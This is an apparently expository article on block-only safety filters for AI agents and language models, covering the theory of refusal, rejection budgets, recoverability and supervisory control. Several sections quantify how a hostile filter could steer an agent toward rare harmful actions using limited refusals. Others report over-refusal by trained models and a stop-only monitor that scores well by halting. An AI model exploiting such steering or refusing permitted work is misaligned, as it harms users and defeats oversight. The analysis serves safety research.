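A second theorem bounds how often the filter disturbs responses that would have been safe without it. Let p be the chance that the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely. The share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most c/(1 − c) times the average of (1 − p)/p over the prompts behind those responses. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the filter disturbs at most 11% of safe responses when the threshold c is 0.5, and at most 3% when c is 0.2.

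The proof uses the odds that a response will turn out unsafe, divided by the starting odds. This ratio starts at 1 and is never negative, and among responses that end safely, its expected next value always equals its current value. A known inequality therefore gives it at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k among those responses. V can fall below c only if the ratio passes a certain level, so the inequality limits how often V does so in responses that end safely.

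Nobody has the exact forecast, so Einbinder and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate it from the model's internal activations. They set the threshold using 1,000 held-out examples, so that the filter would disturb no more than a chosen share of safe responses. This limit holds even if the forecast is poor, as long as the held-out examples resemble those the filter sees in use. The theorem about expected safety, however, requires the forecast to be right.

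They tested the method on small open models, using prompts from three public datasets that include many harmful requests. The share of harmless responses rose from 84% to 93.5% on the first dataset, from 76% to 93.5% on the second and from 86% to 92.5% on the third. These gains came at settings that allowed the filter to disturb 45% to 85% of safe responses. At a limit of 5%, the filter left more than 80% of all responses unchanged, but it made no measurable difference to safety on the two datasets with published figures. Stricter filtering also made responses somewhat less helpful. On the first dataset, the share of helpful responses fell from 50% at the mildest setting to 42% at the strictest. Some of that fall is intended, because the scoring counted complying with a harmful request as helpful.

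The same language model labelled the responses used to train the forecast and judged the final results. The filter may therefore have learned that judge's standards, including its mistakes. The researchers checked 280 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with 91.4% of them, so the gains are probably real, though the exact figures may be somewhat off.

The researchers also give three examples in which the filter turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In one, a user asked how to make a petrol bomb, and the unfiltered model declined and suggested legal projects. The filter blocked one word in the middle of that answer, and the model drew a replacement and then began describing the device. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the average over many responses and not to each one.

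### Agents that do not simply redraw

The formula for the change in risk assumes that the agent redraws from the same probabilities, but many systems do not. In Deng and colleagues' model of a busy period at a call centre, a consultation call comes in with probability 0.85, a complaint call with probability 0.1, and the staff are free with probability 0.05. If the manager blocks complaint calls, the chance that the staff are free rises to 0.15. The chance of a consultation call stays at 0.85, because turning away complaints does not cause more people to ring for advice. When blocking leads to inactivity in this way, it adds risk only if inactivity is dangerous.

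*Formal-language-theoretic Optimal Path Planning For Accommodation of Amortized Uncertainties and Dynamic Effects* (2010) uses a rule that connects the two models. A disabled event keeps its probability, but the system stays in its current state when that event is drawn. If nothing else changes and the system keeps drawing until it gets an enabled event, the chance of each enabled event is its renormalised probability. Each draw takes a step, so the two models give different results when time matters.

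A more general formula covers all these cases. Let F be the chance of harm after a refusal, whatever the agent does next. The filter replaces the risk from the blocked actions, b·H_B, with b·F, so the overall risk changes by b(F − H_B). Blocking therefore raises the risk exactly when harm is more likely after a refusal than it would have been from the blocked actions. With pure redrawing, F is the new overall risk, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

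For the delivery robot, the result depends heavily on its response when the filter refuses route A:

| The robot's response to the refusal | Chance of harm after it (F) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, where stopping is safe | 0% | 3.0% |
| Finds another route as safe as A | 1% | 3.7% |
| Redraws until it picks route B | 10% | 10.0% |
| Tries a worse route it never used before | 20% | 17.0% |

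The figure in the last row exceeds the ceiling of H/(1 − b), which is 12.3% here, because that ceiling holds only for agents that redraw from unchanged probabilities. The subset proof also provides little reassurance here, because the robot reacts to the block.

AI agents can fall anywhere in this table. A language model set to always pick its most probable action might propose the same action again and get stuck instead of redrawing. The agents that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested receive a short explanation with each refusal and revise their proposal in the same situation. F could be much lower than redrawing would suggest if the explanation helps, or higher if the agent looks for a way around the block. *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for coding agents, classifies the bad outcome as "safety loss", meaning that the guardrail introduces abnormal behaviour that was absent without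 it. Experiments are needed to find out how often each response occurs.

### Filters with wrong forecasts

A filter needs to rank actions by risk in roughly the right order, but its estimates don't have to be accurate. If it overestimates every risk by the same factor, it can still block the right actions with a suitable threshold. But if it estimates the risk of the robot's route A at 12% and route B at 8% when B is actually riskier, any threshold between the two will block the wrong route.

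In Einbinder and colleagues' experiments, the forecasts' average calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies, was between 13 and 20 percentage points. Yet given one safe and one unsafe response, the forecasts ranked the pair correctly about 94% to 96% of the time. The filter worked well despite the poor calibration. Its task is probably harder than ranking whole responses, though, because it has to compare alternative next tokens within a single response, where the differences are often slight.

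Small forecast errors do limited damage. Einbinder and colleagues point out that if no forecast is wrong by more than η, only tokens whose true value is within η of the threshold can be wrongly blocked or allowed. The blocked tokens can then be safer than the allowed ones by at most 2η on average, so filtering at one step can raise the risk by at most 2ηb. With errors of up to 5 percentage points and 30% of the probability blocked (b = 0.3), the limit is 3 percentage points. These increases can add up over a long run.

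The researchers also added random noise to the forecasts. With noise twice as large as the forecasts' normal variation, the share of harmless responses was 94.5% on the first dataset, 87.5% on the second and 89.5% on the third, all better than with no filter. But random noise is a mild kind of error because it favours neither safe nor dangerous actions. A consistent bias, such as overestimating the danger of powerful tools, is worse. If the bias makes the filter block mainly actions that are safer than average, the filter raises the risk every time.

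A hostile controller could even exploit an accurate forecast. If it blocks every token with a forecast of at least c and allows only those below c, the theorem's proof with its inequalities reversed shows that the filtered model's expected safety is never higher than the unfiltered model's.

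## How far can a limited number of refusals steer?

A filter that can refuse only a few proposals per step cannot make a rare action likely at any one step. Over several steps, however, two refusals per step can make an unlikely course of events more likely than not.

A rejection budget is the largest number of proposals a filter may refuse at one step before it must accept one or the run stops. OSGuard, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, has a rejection budget of two, because the agent may revise a blocked proposal at most twice and a third refusal ends the run.

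A designer has to decide what happens when the filter runs out of refusals. If the filter must accept the next proposal, an agent can get a harmful action through by proposing it repeatedly. If the run stops instead, a faulty or hostile filter can end any run. In OSGuard's test of 45 full tasks, the guardrail ended two runs by reaching its refusal limit. Without the guardrail, the agent had broken a safety constraint on one of those tasks and completed the other safely.

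### The effect at one step

Suppose the agent draws each proposal independently from the same probabilities, and whoever controls the filter wants one particular action, which has probability p. If the filter can refuse at most k proposals, the agent makes at most k + 1 at this step.

1. Each proposal is something other than the target with probability 1 − p.
2. All k + 1 proposals miss the target with probability (1 − p)^(k+1).
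3. The target therefore comes up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(k+1). No pattern of refusals can do better, because the filter can only allow an action that the agent has proposed.

The controller reaches this limit by refusing everything except the target until the budget runs out. If p is 2%, a budget of two refusals raises the probability to 5.9%, and a budget of four raises it to 9.6%. Reaching 50% would take a budget of 34. With a budget of k, the probability never exceeds (k + 1)p, so two refusals can at most triple the probability of any action at one step.

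If several actions carry some risk, the controller has to decide whether the current proposal is bad enough to accept. Let Q(a) be the chance of eventual harm after action a, and let V_j be the highest average chance of harm that the controller can achieve with j refusals left. With none left, V_0 = Σ p(a)·Q(a), which is the unfiltered risk. Otherwise,

V_j = Σ p(a)·max(Q(a), V_{j−1}).

The controller accepts a proposal if it is at least as dangerous as the average result of using the remaining refusals. For the delivery robot, one refusal raises the risk from 3.7% to 5.6%, and two raise it to 6.9%. Only unlimited refusals raise it to 10%, the risk of route B.

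### The effect over many steps

If the refusal budget renews at every step, the controller can draw many more proposals from the agent. The ten-step agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the backup at each step, so its risk without refusals is about 1%. Two refusals per step allow up to 30 proposals and raise that risk to about 3%.

The increase is much larger when harm requires several actions in a row. If an accident needs five particular actions, each with probability 1/2, it happens in about 3% of unfiltered runs. Two refusals per step raise the probability of each action to 7/8, so the accident happens in 51% of runs. The steering is hard to spot from any single step because none of the five actions is unusual for this agent. If each action has probability 10%, two refusals per step raise the chance of the whole sequence from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 680.

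Mathematicians have found similar effects in random walks, in which a walker moves at random between the points of a network. In *The Power of Two Choices for Random Walks*, Georgakopoulos, Haslegrave and colleagues (2019) let a controller choose between two randomly drawn next points at every step. With this choice, the time to visit all n points of a grid that wraps around at the edges grows in proportion to n. No walk can beat that by more than a constant factor, since each step reaches at most one new point.

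### A limit on the total change

Developers of language models often use best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from a model, scores them and keeps the best. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) measure how far this moves the model from its original behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over outcomes drawn from the new distribution, and it is zero if nothing has changed. They prove that the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 3, the limit is 1.10 − 0.67, or about 0.43.

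The same limit applies to a blocker that can refuse at most n − 1 draws, as long as the draws are independent and the agent carries out one of them. For any set of outcomes with original probability P, the accepted outcome can fall in that set only if at least one of the n draws does, which has probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. Best-of-n reaches this maximum for every set made up of the top-scoring outcomes, so no other way of choosing among n draws can make those sets more likely. The blocker usually falls short of the maximum because it must accept or refuse each draw before seeing the next.

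Earlier papers had treated the formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, so best-of-3 gives the preferred one 7/8 of the time, a divergence of about 0.32. The divergence in this example never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same bound another way and derived bounds for other measures of change.

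A rare harm can become much more likely even when the divergence is small. Raising the probability of a harmful action from 2% to 5.9% nearly triples the risk, but the divergence is only about 0.025 if the other actions keep their relative proportions. The limit of 0.43 is therefore a poor safety guarantee for rare events, and the formula for a single action is more useful.

Beirami and colleagues also cover repeated selection during a long output. The bound on divergence then grows in proportion to the number of choices, so ten choices, each among three draws, allow a divergence of up to 4.3. With no limit on refusals, a filter that refuses until a draw passes some test produces a divergence of log(1/w), where w is the chance that one draw passes. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the divergence is 6.9. The best-of-n bound does not cover OSGuard's rule, because a run that stops after three refusals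 ends in an outcome the agent did not propose.

### Quitting a coin toss

In cryptography, a coin-flipping protocol lets two parties who do not trust each other agree on a random bit by exchanging messages. A dishonest party may be unable to forge a result but can still quit. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, describes this weakness in a well-known protocol by Manuel Blum, where one party can learn the result before quitting. If the other party must still produce a bit and tosses a new coin, a party who wants heads and quits on seeing tails gets heads with probability 3/4. Refusing an action of probability 1/2 once has the same effect.

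More rounds of messages can reduce the quitter's advantage but cannot remove it, as Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*. At every point in the protocol, each party has a default bit that it would output if the other quit. The two default bits are independent before any messages are sent, but they must usually agree by the end. This agreement has to develop during the protocol, and a party can exploit that by quitting.

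For a protocol of r rounds, Cleve considers 4r + 1 attackers. One quits at the start. Each of the others follows the honest program up to a chosen round and then checks its own default bit. If the bit has the value the attacker wants, it sends one more message and then quits. Otherwise it quits at once. If the honest parties agree with probability ½ + ε, the attackers bias the result by at least ε/(4r + 1) on average, so at least one of them biases it by that much. When the honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the bias is at least 1/(8r + 2). In a ten-round protocol with a fair coin, that attacker raises the chance of the result it wants from 50% to at least 51.2%.

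Repeating Blum's protocol over r rounds and taking the majority result lets a party who quits early bias the result by order 1/√r. Moran and colleagues reduced this bias to at most 1/(4r − c), where c is a constant, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Their method hides which round decides the result. The messages before that round reveal nothing about the result, and quitting after it has almost no effect.

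### Skipping blocks in Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain, uses shared randomness to choose who adds each new block of transactions. Participants lock up money as a stake, and a larger stake brings more turns. Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 slots and assigns one participant, the proposer, to each slot. Each block contributes a number to a running value called RANDAO, which helps select later proposers. Proposers cannot choose their number, because it follows from their private key and the current epoch, but they can withhold it by skipping their block.

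A proposer who controls the last k slots of an epoch can decide whether to skip each one, which gives 2^k possible final values. The proposer can calculate all of them in advance and choose the one that brings the most valuable future turns, but loses the reward from any skipped blocks.

*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) computed the largest share of blocks that a proposer could gain this way. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) reproduced these figures with a faster method that also handles more complicated rewards. Both papers simplify the timing slightly by assuming that each epoch's final value determines the next epoch's proposers.

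| Share of the stake | Largest share of blocks | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.048% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 4.8% |

The gains are small partly because useful opportunities are rare. Without manipulation, a proposer with 10% of the stake holds the last slot in 10% of epochs and the last two slots in 1%. The gains grow if consecutive blocks are worth more together than separately. In one model, a proposer earns a large bonus for five or more blocks in a row, which might come from manipulating a price across them. With 30% of the stake, withholding raises total rewards in this model by a little over 10%. Alpturer and colleagues describe the model as an illustration and did not fit it to current Ethereum data.

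### What carries over to agents

In all these settings, a party that can only withhold still influences the result, and its influence depends on how many useful opportunities it gets. The exact figures carry over to software agents only under particular conditions, of which independent redraws are the least realistic. The agent in OSGuard, for instance, revises its proposal in light of the guardrail's feedback. If p_i is the probability that the agent proposes the target after i refusals, the formula becomes

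1 − (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1)…(1 − p_k).

If the target action's probability rises from 2% to 10% after one refusal and 30% after two, the agent proposes it within three attempts in 38% of cases, compared with 5.9% for independent redraws, where the probability stays at 2%. An agent that never repeats a refused proposal can be even easier to steer. On the server with the filling disk, where deleting the backup is one of three options, refusing the other two forces such an agent to delete it, however small the original probability. An agent that keeps proposing the same harmless action would use up the allowed refusals without reaching the target.

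A filter can also steer more effectively if it knows what the agent will propose next. An Ethereum proposer can calculate the result of every combination of skipped blocks, whereas a filter normally has to refuse a proposal without knowing what will replace it. Feldheim and Li (2019) measure the value of this knowledge in *Load balancing under d-thinning*. An overseer places n balls into n bins and tries to keep the number in the fullest bin as low as possible. For each ball, bins are suggested at random, one at a time, and the overseer may reject up to d − 1 of them but must decide on each before seeing the next. When n is large, the fullest bin holds about d(d·log n/log log n)^(1/d) balls. If the overseer instead sees two random bins at once and picks the emptier one, the fullest bin holds only about log log n/log 2. For large enough n, this is lower than the overseer can achieve with any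 fixed number of blind refusals. A hostile filter with a copy of the agent and its random numbers could gain a similar advantage, because it could work out in advance where each pattern of refusals would lead.

A proposer on Ethereum also loses the reward for any block it withholds. If part of that reward passes to the next block, a proposer who controls both slots loses less, and manipulation becomes more profitable. Alpturer and colleagues calculated extra penalties that would remove almost all of the gain from manipulation for proposers with 5% to 10% of the stake. The penalties are heaviest for skipping the final slots and for skipping several together, so they are small for honest participants who occasionally miss a slot by accident.

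A filter usually loses nothing by refusing an agent's action, while the user has to wait. A cap on refusals for the whole session makes them scarce. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of a harmful action. The risk of harm is 18% without a filter, and two refusals at every step can raise it to 45%. With only twenty refusals for the whole session, close to the limit in Claude Code's auto mode, the filter can raise the risk to at most about 20%. But a session cap gives little protection when harm depends on a few key steps. In the accident that needs five actions in a row, the filter can raise the risk from 3% to 51% with at most ten refusals.

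## What if the blocked action would have prevented harm?

Blocking an action can do harm even when it doesn't steer the agent, because the situation can get worse while the agent does nothing. If a filter stops an agent from installing a security patch during an attack, the server stays vulnerable. Blocking a payment on its due date makes it late, and blocking a steering command can leave a car on course for a collision.

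The earlier formula for the change in risk, b(F − H_B), still applies in these cases if F, the chance of harm after a refusal, includes harm from waiting. Suppose an agent always proposes the patch, which closes the security hole but has a 2% chance of breaking the server, and gives up if the filter refuses. If attackers have a 30% chance of getting into an unpatched server that day, the filter raises the risk of serious harm from 2% to 30%. The subset proof still holds, but the filter has blocked a necessary action, and anyone who can provoke a refusal at the right moment can do the same damage.

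### When it is too late to refuse

A filter has to refuse while the agent can still do something safe instead. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use a definition from control theory to work out when that is. Let m(s) be the margin in state s, meaning its distance from failure. For a shopping agent with a budget, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart, so it is negative exactly when the agent has overspent. If the surroundings respond deterministically, let

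M(s) = max over policies of [min over present and future times t of m(s_t)].

M(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it follows the best possible policy from s onwards. If M(s) ≥ 0, the state is recoverable, because some policy avoids failure for good. If M(s) is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does.

Many filters check only whether the next state is a failure, not whether the agent can still avoid failure from there. The difference matters for Pandya and colleagues' simulated car, which travels at a constant 10 metres per second, has a turning radius of 12 metres, and chooses every half-second whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. Suppose it is heading directly for a long wall 19 metres away. It needs 12 metres to turn parallel to the wall, so it cannot avoid a crash once it is closer than that.

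1. At 19 metres, the agent proposes going straight. That takes the car to 14 metres, which is not a collision, so the filter allows it.
2. At 14 metres, the agent proposes going straight again, and the filter allows it because the car will still be 9 metres from the wall. But from 9 metres, no steering can avoid a crash.
3. At 9 metres, the filter allows the agent to go straight once more.
4. At 4 metres, all three choices hit the wall within the next half-second, so the filter refuses them all. The car crashes 0.4 seconds later.

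A filter that checked for recoverability would have blocked the car from going straight at 14 metres, when it could still turn away with 2 metres to spare. The agent would still have to propose the turn in time. On a real road the car would cover those 2 metres in a fifth of a second, so one slow or wasted proposal could cause the crash.

The definition of M assumes that something can pick the best action, which a block-only filter cannot do. The filter can protect the agent only in states from which the agent will itself propose a safe action before time runs out. It may therefore be unable to protect a poor driver in many states that a good driver could handle.

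Checking the next step is enough if the filter recognises every harmful action and nothing gets worse while the agent waits. An agent that edits documents can stop at any point without the documents changing, so a filter can wait until the agent proposes a harmful edit and then block it. This doesn't work for the car, because the filter cannot block its forward motion.

### A guardrail trained to recover

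Pandya and colleagues argue that guardrails for AI agents should replace dangerous actions as well as detect them. They presented one such guardrail, ReGuard, at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. ReGuard uses a single network as both the monitor and the fallback policy. The network is a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning in simulators to estimate the smallest future margin after each possible action. If the estimate for the agent's proposed action falls below zero, ReGuard replaces that action with the one that has the highest estimate.

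The researchers tested it in three simulated settings. In the first, a language model steers a car past two round obstacles, using only a written description of the scene, and fails if it hits something or leaves the road. In the second, an agent on a shopping site has a limited number of moves to bring a cart's total under $50 before checkout. The third repeats the driving task, but a simulated human drives and the guardrail can only give written advice.

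In the driving test, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that received the car's exact position instead of a text description succeeded in 85.2% of runs and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%. Each system had full control of the car in these runs, so the figures do not measure how well ReGuard filters another agent's proposed actions.

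The researchers used guardrails to supervise three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The guardrails intervened only when they detected danger. The researchers compared ReGuard with a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text. They retrained the monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a failure, and its only response was to stop.

The stop-only monitor had the lowest recorded failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it stopped the car. Pandya and colleagues say that it gets to "cheat", since a real car cannot stop instantly when a crash is imminent. A test that counted only failures would have ranked this monitor first, although its success rate was no higher than that of the unguarded agents. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

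The researchers also gave the stop-only monitor a fallback policy that steered the car when the monitor detected danger. Success rates still barely improved, even though the better of the two policies they tried had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout. The monitor checked only the next step, so it often handed over control too late for the car to recover.

The shopping test is an example without physical danger. Pandya and colleagues show a cart of seven items costing $469.89, from which the agent can remove at most five. An unguarded Llama model first removes items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowers the total, so a filter that checks whether the next step makes things worse would allow all three. But after the third, the agent is bound to fail even though it has two removals left, because the cheapest pair it can be left with costs $50.99, which is 99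 cents over budget. It finishes at $118.98, while ReGuard finishes at $40.94.

ReGuard met the budget in seven of eight carts, compared with four or five for the Llama models. Eight carts are too few for a reliable estimate of how large the advantage is, and GPT-4o also met the budget in seven without any special training.

When ReGuard advised the simulated driver only at moments it classified as dangerous, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. For this test the researchers supplied the correct steering action, so ReGuard only had to phrase the advice persuasively.

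The general argument for recovering instead of stopping is strong, but the experiments tested it only with small models in simple simulators. Training needed a simulator that could reliably show which actions led to harm, and few office tasks have one. Pandya and colleagues also give no formal guarantee that ReGuard will keep an agent safe.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. An interlock had delayed the ground spoilers, panels that help the aircraft brake by reducing the wings' lift and pressing the wheels onto the runway, and the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft by directing engine thrust forwards.

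Both devices are dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's systems blocked them until sensors indicated that it had landed. The reversers required the shock absorbers on both main landing gears to be compressed. The spoilers required either that or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The crew could not override these conditions.

The crew expected a sudden change in wind, so they approached fast, and they banked right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched the wet runway first. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the left gear was not compressed enough for the computer to detect a landing, which delayed the spoilers and reversers by about nine seconds. The pilots had set the reversers to full about four seconds after first contact, so the interlock blocked that command for roughly five seconds.

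According to the flight data, the right gear touched down at 170 knots with 2,030 metres of runway left. By the time the left gear was down, the aircraft was at 154 knots with 1,275 metres left. It then slowed by an average of 1.9 metres per second every second and left the runway at 72 knots. At that rate, it needed about 1,640 metres to stop when the interlock released the devices, so an overrun was already unavoidable. The same braking from first contact would have stopped it in about 2,000 metres, just short of the runway's end. That margin is too small to show that earlier braking would have prevented the accident, especially as the wings were still carrying part of the aircraft's weight, but earlier braking would almost certainly have reduced its speed at the end of the runway.

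The Polish investigators blamed the crew's decisions, including continuing to land with a strong tailwind. They added that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's ability to brake. The interlock worked as its designers intended. It used compressed shock absorbers as evidence that the aircraft was on the ground, and in this landing they compressed late.

### The risks of a fallback

Adding a fallback action can prevent harm from inaction, but the mechanism is then no longer block-only, so the subset proof no longer covers it. A hostile controller could also use the fallback to choose actions that the agent would never propose.

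Even an honest fallback can fail, and a monitor that overestimates the fallback may intervene too late. ReGuard correctly identified 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but only 56% of those from which it could not. It therefore let through nearly half of the unrecoverable actions, which were the most important to block.

Stopping a vehicle is itself a fallback action, and a bad one in some places. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, which stranded some passengers on an expressway. There were minor collisions,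 but police reported no injuries. Stopping may be sensible for one faulty car on a quiet street, but it is much more dangerous on an expressway, and a hundred cars stopping at once can block a city's roads.

A stationary car can also endanger people outside it. On 1 March 2026, a car run by Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, Texas, in which a gunman killed three people and injured 15. The ambulance took another route, and a police officer moved the car. Waymo told Axios that the episode lasted less than three minutes (*Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026). Local officials said it had not significantly hindered the emergency response (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

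In a July letter to developers, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services and said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". Some cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, while others had driven into active emergency scenes. Making cars stop more readily or less readily therefore won't solve the problem on its own, because the cars have to recognise which response the situation calls for.

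### Where refusing works

Refusal works best when all the danger comes from the thing refused. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that refusal therefore suits text better than actions. If a chatbot is about to write bomb-making instructions, the harm lies in the text, so withholding the text prevents it. But the harm of an action depends on its context. Deleting a user's account may be routine or disastrous, depending on what the user authorised and whether the instruction really came from them.

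Li and Zhao conclude that refusing an action is not safe in itself, because it strands the user. They propose limiting the scope of actions instead, for example by giving an agent access to one folder rather than the whole account. An external check would allow each action, narrow it or pass it to a human. When it narrows an action, the check would not be block-only, because it replaces the proposed action with a different one.

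They mainly criticize refusal that developers train into the model. In one study they cite, models trained to resist malicious instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. That is a severe loss of usefulness, but it does not show that an external filter would cause damage by blocking the same actions.

The distinction between text and actions also has exceptions on both sides. ReGuard's advice to the simulated driver was only text, yet withholding it would have left some drivers on course for an obstacle. Deleting the only backup is an action, yet refusing to do it averts the harm completely. A better test is whether the danger comes from the agent's output or already exists without it. Refusing removes a danger that comes from the output, but it may remove the only protection against one that already exists.

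Stopping is therefore right for much of the work that software agents do. If a filter wrongly blocks an agent from renaming some files, the user can approve the change the next morning and loses only time, but a wrong approval may destroy work that nobody can restore. A fallback would add little in such cases and could introduce new mistakes.

### Acting, asking or refusing

An agent can choose between acting, asking and refusing by comparing the expected penalty for each. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies this rule to robots that receive written instructions. It sets a penalty of 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear and safe one. The penalty for asking is 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to go ahead. There is no penalty for carrying out a clear instruction or refusing an unsafe one.

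If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe, the expected costs are:

- acting: 20(1 − p)
- asking: p + 2(1 − p)
- refusing: 4p

The robot picks the lowest, so it acts if p is above 18/19 (about 95%), refuses if p is below 40%, and asks in between. Under the full scheme, it should also ask about ambiguous instructions and refuse impossible ones.

Derner presents these costs as preferences, not measurements, and they describe situations in which a wrong refusal does little damage. The thresholds change a great deal when waiting is dangerous. Suppose that refusing a needed action costs 60, as it might during an attack on a server, and that asking about one costs 15 because the answer takes time. If the other costs stay the same, the rule gives these thresholds:

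| Situation | Refuse if p is below | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Derner's costs | 40% | 95% |
| Waiting is dangerous, but someone can answer | 4% | 55% |
| Waiting is dangerous, and nobody can answer in time | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, asking has no advantage over refusing, so the agent acts whenever 20(1 − p) is less than 60p. Even an action that is only 30% likely to be right is worth taking. The threshold depends on the size of the losses. If a wrong action could lead to a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, the agent would need to be about 94% sure.

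At the other extreme, suppose that refusing a needed action does no harm. Refusing is then never worse than acting or asking, whatever p is. Anyone who calls a block-only filter harmless is in effect making this assumption.

The rule also needs reliable probabilities. Derner's system estimates them by questioning a language model several times, and in tests it carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler methods. The tests used small models and written scenarios rather than physical robots. A version that relied only on a vote among ten of the model's answers did worse. With two of the six model configurations, it never carried out a clear instruction, because even a unanimous vote did not produce a high enough probability for the rule to allow action. A filter can therefore refuse or question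 every instruction even if its designer has set sensible costs.

Asking for confirmation can suddenly do more harm when many agents ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion.

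Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the local transport authority, SFCTA. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

Staffing helps explain why such a backlog can form. Axios reported that by March 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. That may be plenty when each car occasionally needs help, but a citywide power cut makes many cars need help with the same problem at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Under the cost rule, better information raises p when crossing is safe,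 so the car can cross without waiting for an assistant.

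## What is a nonblocking supervisor, and how is one computed?

A nonblocking supervisor is a block-only filter that always leaves the system a way to finish its work. Given a complete model of the system, an engineer can compute one that blocks no more actions than necessary.

A stalled car or an unpatched server is in danger because its surroundings keep changing, but refusals can also trap a system when nothing around it changes. If two programs each hold a file that the other needs, both will wait forever. A filter can let this happen even if each of its decisions looks fine at the time. To prevent it, the filter has to refuse a request while both programs can still finish.

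Supervisory control theory, the source of the subset proof, is the oldest full theory of control by disabling alone. Its founding paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987), reduced designing a supervisor to finding the largest set of acceptable histories that disabling can enforce. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that other researchers responded with anything from indifference to hostility. One reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal to consider the paper accepted it. Ramadge and Wonham chose the word "supervisor" to distinguish it from a controller, which normally forces things to happen.

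### Getting stuck short of completion

The theory models the plant as an automaton, which has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a list of the events that lead from one state to another. The designer also marks some states as completed. A marked state might be one where a task is finished or a machine is in working order.

*Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) models an office printer that can be idle, working or broken. Starting a job takes the printer from idle to working. It returns to idle when the job finishes or someone stops it. It can also break down while working, and a repair makes it idle again. Cai marks idle and working as completed states. A supervisor can disable starting, stopping and repairing, but not a breakdown or the normal end of a job.

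In this theory, a system is "blocking" if it can reach a state from which no sequence of events leads to a marked state. The term does not refer to refusing an action, so a system with no filter can be blocking, and a supervisor that refuses many actions can still leave the system nonblocking.

For example, the printer system becomes blocking if the owner can throw a broken printer away. Nothing more can happen to a discarded printer, and Cai does not mark that state as completed, so it is a deadlock. In another version, the owner sells the broken printer instead, and Cai marks the sold state. This automaton has the same shape but is nonblocking, so whether a system is blocking depends on what the designer counts as completion. A system can also get stuck in a livelock, where events continue but can never lead to a marked state. A robot is in a livelock if it can only drive back and forth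 between two rooms and its destination is elsewhere.

To put the condition in symbols, let L_S be the set of histories that are possible under a supervisor S, and let C_S be the set of those that end in a marked state. For any set of histories X, write pre(X) for the set of all their opening stretches, including the full histories themselves. The supervised system is nonblocking if

L_S = pre(C_S).

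Nonblocking means that every history the system can produce can be extended to a completed one. It doesn't guarantee that the system will reach completion.

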